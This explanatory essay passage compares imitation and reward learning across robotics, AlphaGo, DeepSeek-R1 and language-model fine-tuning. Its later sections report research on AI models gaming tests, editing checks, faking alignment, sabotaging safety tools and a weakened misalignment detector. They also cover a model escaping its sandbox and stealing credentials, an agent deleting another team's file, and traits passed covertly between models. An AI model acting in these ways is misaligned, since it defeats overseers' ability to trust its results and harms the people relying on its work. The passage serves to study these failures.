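All these robots had to get information about force from a source other than the video. Kareer and colleagues taught their model to open and close its gripper from robot data alone, because it is hard to judge from video how far a hand has closed around an object. HumanEgo allows only an open or a closed grip, which is enough for cups and cranks, but the policy can't choose how hard to squeeze. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a policy on wrist movements but not finger movements, it often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early, even after training on robot demonstrations.

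Paliwal and colleagues relied on the simulator to supply the forces. They also pushed the simulated object at random during the search, so that a firm grip would score better than one that balanced the object on the fingertips. Simulated physics is approximate, however, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip on a real robot.

People can wear gloves with touch sensors while they demonstrate, as in a system called RoboPaint, but this is much less convenient than recording ordinary video. Wang and colleagues report that measurements of force and touch are still not standard in large collections of robot demonstrations either.

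With a single camera, software may also be unable to detect whether a hand is touching a cup or only passing in front of it. Videos of people contain few of the mistakes that robots make, which is one reason Chen and colleagues needed the robots' own attempts to adapt their models.

Head-mounted cameras record how people move their heads to see better, which a fixed robot camera can't do. In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings to train a robot that carries a camera on a separate arm. The robot learns to move the camera as well as its grippers, so it can look inside a cabinet for a bowl before reaching for it. It still needs teleoperated demonstrations of each task.

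## What do game players and language models show about imitation and reward?

A computer can play millions of board games in a few days, while a robot can practise only as fast as its arms move. Researchers can therefore train similar game programs with and without human examples and compare them by having them play each other. Language models allow another test because they are first trained by imitation on an enormous scale, and engineers can then measure what reward adds.

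### AlphaGo with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that researchers trained the first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, a method called behaviour cloning. The program then improved by playing against itself. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

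AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, without using human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the human games don't explain all of this difference. Two changes to the network's design, tested separately, each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

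For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It chose the same move as the human player in 60.4% of test positions. The imitating network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting training, despite being worse at predicting human moves.

Unlike the clone, AlphaGo Master went on to practise against itself after learning from human games. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the human games may not account for the whole gap.

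AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that people play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned about "ladders" only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

### A program that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero's training includes a kind of imitation, although no person supplies the examples. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using its network to suggest moves and judge positions. This search usually finds better moves than the network suggests at first glance. Training then makes the following loss small, apart from a term that discourages large weights:

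(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each possible move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's. The second part is the behaviour cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. The search improves as the network does, so the demonstrator keeps getting better, unlike a fixed collection of human games.

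Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was more powerful because it was not constrained by the limits of human knowledge. But Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. The program had the exact rules, so it did not have to learn how each move would change the board. It could also score every finished game without a human judge.

A program that learns a game by playing itself has three advantages that a robot folding shirts lacks. First, even two players who move at random produce a winner, so the reward isn't sparse as it is for the four-step lock. Second, its opponent is as strong as it is, so it wins about half the time, which is when a win-or-lose signal carries the most information. Third, it can practice quickly because many computers can play at once. At 0.4 seconds per move and roughly 200 moves per game, the first 4.9 million games would take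 about 12 years if played one after another.

### What imitation gives a language model

Language models are the largest test of imitation without a body. They learn from trillions of tokens of text, mostly about a world they have never acted in. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) measured how much reward could improve such a model. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text, and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training it with reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage.

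For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct answers and also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its final answer. The update compared each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean)/standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, counting only correctness. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

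As with the four-step lock, a reward for correct answers teaches the model nothing if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 93% chance of including at least one right answer. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 includes a right answer. A network with random weights would write gibberish and practically never earn the reward. Imitation had already made success common enough for reward to work in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it isn't a language version of AlphaGo Zero.

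DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers began training the final model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They also rewarded it for keeping to one language, although this slightly reduced its performance.

### Do examples only teach memorisation?

AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved on the kind of task they practised. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the task changes. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a language model that can also read images, on examples. They then continued training one copy with reward and another with examples, using the same amount of computation for each.

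In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right". The researchers also changed the city and the colour of the cards.

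| Test | Before | More reward | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City as text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| City as images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| City as images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

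The scores for new directions are the share of correct steps. Training with reward raised scores in every test, while training on further examples lowered them. But reward training failed in the text version of the card task when the researchers skipped the initial training on examples, because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. During reward training, the model could also revise its answers after feedback from the checker. Its score under the new card values rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one.

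The prompt stated the card values, but they never changed during training, so a model could fit the examples while ignoring that part of the prompt. When Lin and Zhang (2025) varied the prompts during training in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, the models handled new instructions well. Adding worked reasoning also helped on harder problems. With both changes, training on examples matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

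Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, it had improved a lot in mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere. After eight passes, its score on difficult science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on solutions to a simple arithmetic game also improved both scores, which suggests that the model had learned habits such as checking and backtracking. Weaker models mainly copied the length of the solutions. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

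In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's average score on other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct answer per question helped less. Imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning when it used the same number of answers, about 138,000. Roughly 98,000 of these were wrong, but imitation still worked, perhaps because the wrong answers contained useful steps.

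The best version did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its examples came from the model that had already learned by reward. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on broad skills, but not that it could have produced them without reward. Chu and colleagues' result seems to come more from narrow examples than from a general limit of imitation.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

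A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

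| Training steps with reward | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The reward nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. Given many attempts at the 30 problems on AIME 2024, another model solved 23 before reward training and 19 after it, all of them among the original 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting model's success. The researchers read its solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one collection and found correct reasoning for 24.

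By contrast, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model however many attempts each was allowed. DeepSeek-R1 had itself improved through reward, so imitation can pass on abilities that another model developed partly by reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues' measure makes a large practical gain look small. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Raising the success rate per attempt to 50% barely changes pass@256, but makes the model much more useful to someone who wants one good answer.

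Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the decline to training for too long in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.) Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, success on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, success within 256 attempts rose above the starting model's level on difficult tests.

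A few examples can also make unsolved problems usable for training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated both steps for three rounds. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The examples made new methods available to the models, and reward then made the models use them more reliably.

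*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) found less sign of new abilities in 20 reward-trained models released by other groups. Some of these models scored higher mainly because they finished their answers before reaching the length limit. When the starting models already had enough room to finish, reward mostly made correct answers more frequent. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to scores. These starting models had already learned to write long solutions, many by imitating stronger models, so they may have had less left to gain.

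An increase in reliability can still amount to a new ability on a long task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward builds new abilities by making a model better at subtasks it can already solve. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so the proof is out of reach in practice. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, without teaching it any new kind of step, it completes the proof 36% of the time.

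*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward changed which outputs a model was likely to produce but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. This result doesn't rule out that reward can lead a model to combine old steps in new ways. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what a model can already do. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and reward may produce more or less new behaviour in those larger models.

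### Sutton's case against starting with imitation

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argues that language models are the wrong starting point, no matter how much reward-based training engineers add later. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he says predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. In his view, there is no right thing to say without a goal, so there is no ground truth to check the model's output against. He concludes that imitation can't even supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth.

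Patel replied that imitation lets a model get some answers right, and that reward can then improve it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports this. Text prediction had no goal in Sutton's sense, but the later training did, and the checker could mark each answer right or wrong. What the model had learned from text was a useful first guess when judged by that goal. Sutton's premise is a good objection to imitation on its own, but it doesn't show that imitation is a bad place to start.

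Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. A model can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by calculation, but it has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world. He also said that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and don't change when something unexpected happens. The claim about prediction is too strong, because predicting a written report of an experiment often requires predicting its result. The failure to change is a serious limitation of any model whose weights stay fixed after training, since it can't permanently learn the details of a new job.

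Another of Sutton's premises is that animals have no basic process of imitation, only prediction and trial and error. Heyes's view that animals learn from others by ordinary associative mechanisms partly supports him, though the evidence from apes and children is mixed. When Patel pointed out that people in the Arctic must learn seal hunting from their elders, Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to more basic kinds of learning. Even if he is right about animals, engineers can give a machine recorded actions that no animal receives.

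Sutton also argues from the history of AI. He accepts that starting with human knowledge needn't be harmful, but says that researchers who do so get locked into it and lose to methods that learn from experience. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, but it could learn without human games because even random play produced winners, whereas random text doesn't produce correct proofs. Sutton's prediction may still come true if someone finds a way to learn language and mathematics from experience alone.

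### Can a system that began by imitating make discoveries?

In a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton made the narrower claim that ordinary generative AI produces variety but can't tell which of its new ideas are good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A discoverer has to produce different ideas, test them and keep the ones that work.

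Sutton counts AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among systems capable of real discovery, because each has some way to test its output. Yet AlphaGo was first trained on human games, and Claude Code runs on a language model first trained on human text. His examples therefore suggest that a system must be able to test its output to make discoveries, but not that it must avoid imitation.

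Mathematics suits this kind of discovery because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. If a language model trained first on human text and then with reward proves a theorem nobody had proved before, it can't have copied the proof from its training text.

Such a proof would refute the idea that a system trained first to imitate people can only repeat what they already know. It wouldn't refute Sutton's 2026 claim, because the model's training included reward as well as imitation, and a computer can check the proof exactly. It also wouldn't show whether such systems can make discoveries in fields where testing an idea takes a year in a laboratory.

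The proof also wouldn't show how much reward had contributed. A model that has only learned to predict text could, in principle, make discoveries if it wrote many proofs and a checker kept the valid ones. Imitation would then supply the variation, and the checker would evaluate and select. Yue and colleagues' results make this plausible for problems that a model solves once in a few hundred attempts, but a 20-step proof could take a million attempts. Researchers could test this by giving a model with no reward training the same problem, the same checker and the same amount of computation. If it also found a proof, reward would not have been necessary for the discovery.

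## What unwanted behaviour does each way of teaching produce?

An agent that learns by imitation tends to pick up its teacher's faults. Training on reward can produce faults that no teacher has, because the agent will do whatever earns the reward, even if the designer meant to reward something else. Language models learn in both ways, and a fault they pick up from examples can grow once they train on reward.

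### Earning the reward without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the teacher wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an early example from CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would be good at finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a positive reward cycle, a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

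Language models are often rewarded for writing code that passes tests, which they can sometimes do without solving the problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for somebody else's fix. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers.

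Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published tests with 25 scenarios, each variant repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

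### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also behaves worse in other ways. The researchers took a model trained to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it with reward in real programming environments used in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that all the study's measures of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) rose sharply at that point.

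CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists behaviours that emerged without anyone training the model to do them, including pretending to share the developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and cooperating with hackers. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In one test, however, a hacking group offered to free the model if it gave them secret access to a system, and the model considered the offer but turned it down, partly because it might get caught.

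When the researchers trained the model further on human preferences, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked much better. The model still cheated, but it showed far less of the other bad behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against cheating increased that behaviour. This may be because a model that cheats despite a warning learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, which it wouldn't learn from cheating with permission.

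*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), an earlier paper on imitation, suggests another explanation: the instruction already makes the model likely to show the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait generally. The model may then learn to show it only in response to something in the prompt.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main experiment with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat eventually cheated nearly every time, and their misalignment rose as they learned. Models trained on a version without loopholes showed no such rise, so the cheating seems to have caused it, rather than reward training itself. As in the main experiment, permission to cheat kept misalignment low, at about the level of models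 that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from giving permission.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but this stated approval didn't protect it from learning misaligned behaviour when it cheated. After reward training, all four runs with the documents had higher misalignment scores than any of the five without them.

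A larger Anthropic experiment in August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, produced a narrower kind of misbehaviour. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulations based on real security incidents, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which it had never done before this training. But it behaved well in evaluations that had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. They concluded that the model was pursuing reward within each task, which made its misalignment hard to detect in ordinary tests.

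Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this tendency. They trained one copy of a model on documents implying that the grader prefers programming style A and another authority prefers style B. A second copy got the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (share of A when the grader prefers A) − (share of A when the grader prefers B)

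If the first copy uses style A 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 points. A model that ignores the grader has a gap of about 0. In an OpenAI model trained for ability, before any safety training, the gap tended to grow during reward training. In a separate model trained to cheat, the gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

These experiments deliberately used environments with loopholes, so they don't show how often such problems arise when developers try to close the loopholes. Cheating also isn't inevitable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 programming problems where reward produced less cheating than the researchers expected. This may be because the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily apply cheating learned on one problem to others.

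### What imitation passes on

A clone inherits its demonstrator's mistakes, habits and limits, and causal confusion can add new faults.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how a small inherited fault can become a large one. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer into a program. It could also edit the test or the problem. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the test passed but the arithmetic didn't solve the original problem.

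Only two of eight models learned to cheat when first trained with reward for passing the test. The other models were also trained to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. These had been filtered to keep only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but some passed because o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Cheats made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

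After imitation alone, the models hardly ever cheated on the task. When reward training followed, several learned to cheat within about 100 steps, though Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of attempts. It overrode the test, as the examples did, whereas a smaller model trained by reward alone changed the target number. In Qwen2.5-7B, cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the share of apparently successful solutions that were cheats rose from 3% to 38%.

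Agents can also learn to cheat from each other while they work. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which programming agents faced a faulty test and were told not to get around it. In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw the grader accept a teammate's shortcut broke the rules themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Like the children who watched Bandura's film, the agents were influenced by what happened to the one they observed as well as by what it did. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

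### Traits hidden in numbers

Removing the bad examples that engineers can recognise isn't always enough to stop one model from passing a trait to another, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 when they introduced subliminal learning. The researchers instruct a language model (the teacher) to love cats and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a second model (the student) to imitate the rest. The student never sees the instruction or the word "cat", but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before this training. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent tendencies can pass between models in the same way.

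In the original experiments, this happened only when teacher and student started from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why that helps. Let Δ be the small change in the network's weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given set of inputs, let J be the table of how much each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. We can measure how far this step goes in the teacher's direction by multiplying it by Δ:

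Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even when it copies only numbers. If the student has a different starting point, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation also doesn't prove that the trait will pass on.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by learning a small addition to the weights instead of changing them all. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50% of the time under the same background instructions as in training, but only 13% without them.

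Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all of a small model's weights. They also found that a shared starting point makes it much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students, and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did:

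| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely push any of these shares above 5%. The first three rows compare models with 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to leading models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers in these models with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained, so part of the signal came simply from how often each number appeared.

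### What does punishment teach?

Khalifa and colleagues tested punishment on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated most. An honest solution received a reward of 1, a failure 0, and a cheat 1 − p, where p was the penalty. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q receives q on average, so cheating is still rewarded more when q is below 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.25, honesty is rewarded more only on problems the model can solve honestly more than 75% of the time. A penalty of 0.75 lowers this threshold to 25%, which helps explain why larger penalties worked better.

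All the penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. On ordinary programming problems, cheating fell from 38% to 15%. Forbidding the model to edit the tests also reduced cheating, but its honest success rate fell to about 40%, or to zero with the stricter wording.

Punishment can suppress a machine's visible misbehaviour without removing the underlying tendency, as Skinner suspected it did in animals. A low rate of cheating in a punished model is therefore weaker evidence that the tendency is absent than the same rate in a model that never learned to cheat.

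### Is imitation safer?

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that demonstrations could prevent failures like the boat's. Nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would too. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes demonstrations as a more natural way to convey subtle preferences, but calls for additional safeguards.

Reward training can make rare behaviour common, while imitation tends to keep it rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses a loophole that earns more reward than doing the task as intended. A perfect clone would use it just as often. Reward training makes the loophole more likely each time it turns up, and if the odds kept doubling, most attempts would use it after 14 doublings. Reward can therefore lead an agent to behaviour far from anything people do, which is also how AlphaGo Zero found moves that no human had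 played. An imitator's faults are usually ones that somebody could have noticed in the demonstrator.

This argument is strongest when the demonstrators are careful people and the learner stays in situations they have shown it. A clone that drifts into other situations may behave unlike any human. Recorded human behaviour also includes lying and cheating. The demonstrator is increasingly another model, which may have learned its habits from reward, as o4-mini had. A student that copies such a model can pick up reward hacking without receiving any reward itself.

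Imitation, like reward, can turn a narrow fault into a broad one. Jose and Stastny describe an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code that came with no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

The two kinds of fault also respond differently to better teaching. Developers can repair a faulty reward, but a learner that keeps searching may find another loophole. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers made 305 fixes during one training run across 114 collections of training environments, some of which had been leaking answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its developers had an agent attack their training environments and repaired them until the agent found no more loopholes. A more capable agent might still find some.

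Bad demonstrations can be easier to deal with, because a fixed set of examples doesn't change in response to the learner. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat from the examples before training, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated even after reward training. It solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. But they could check every answer exactly, which is impossible for most tasks people want a model to do. Filtering also isn't reliable against subliminal traits, and using a teacher built from a different model is probably a better precaution against them.

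Imitation is probably safer for a task that demonstrators already do well, as long as someone can check their work. It helps less when engineers want a machine to outperform its demonstrators, because they then usually add reward, and the search for higher reward starts from the imitated faults. But reward training doesn't have to lead to widespread cheating. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the models with the most capable agents had the lowest rates of cheating.
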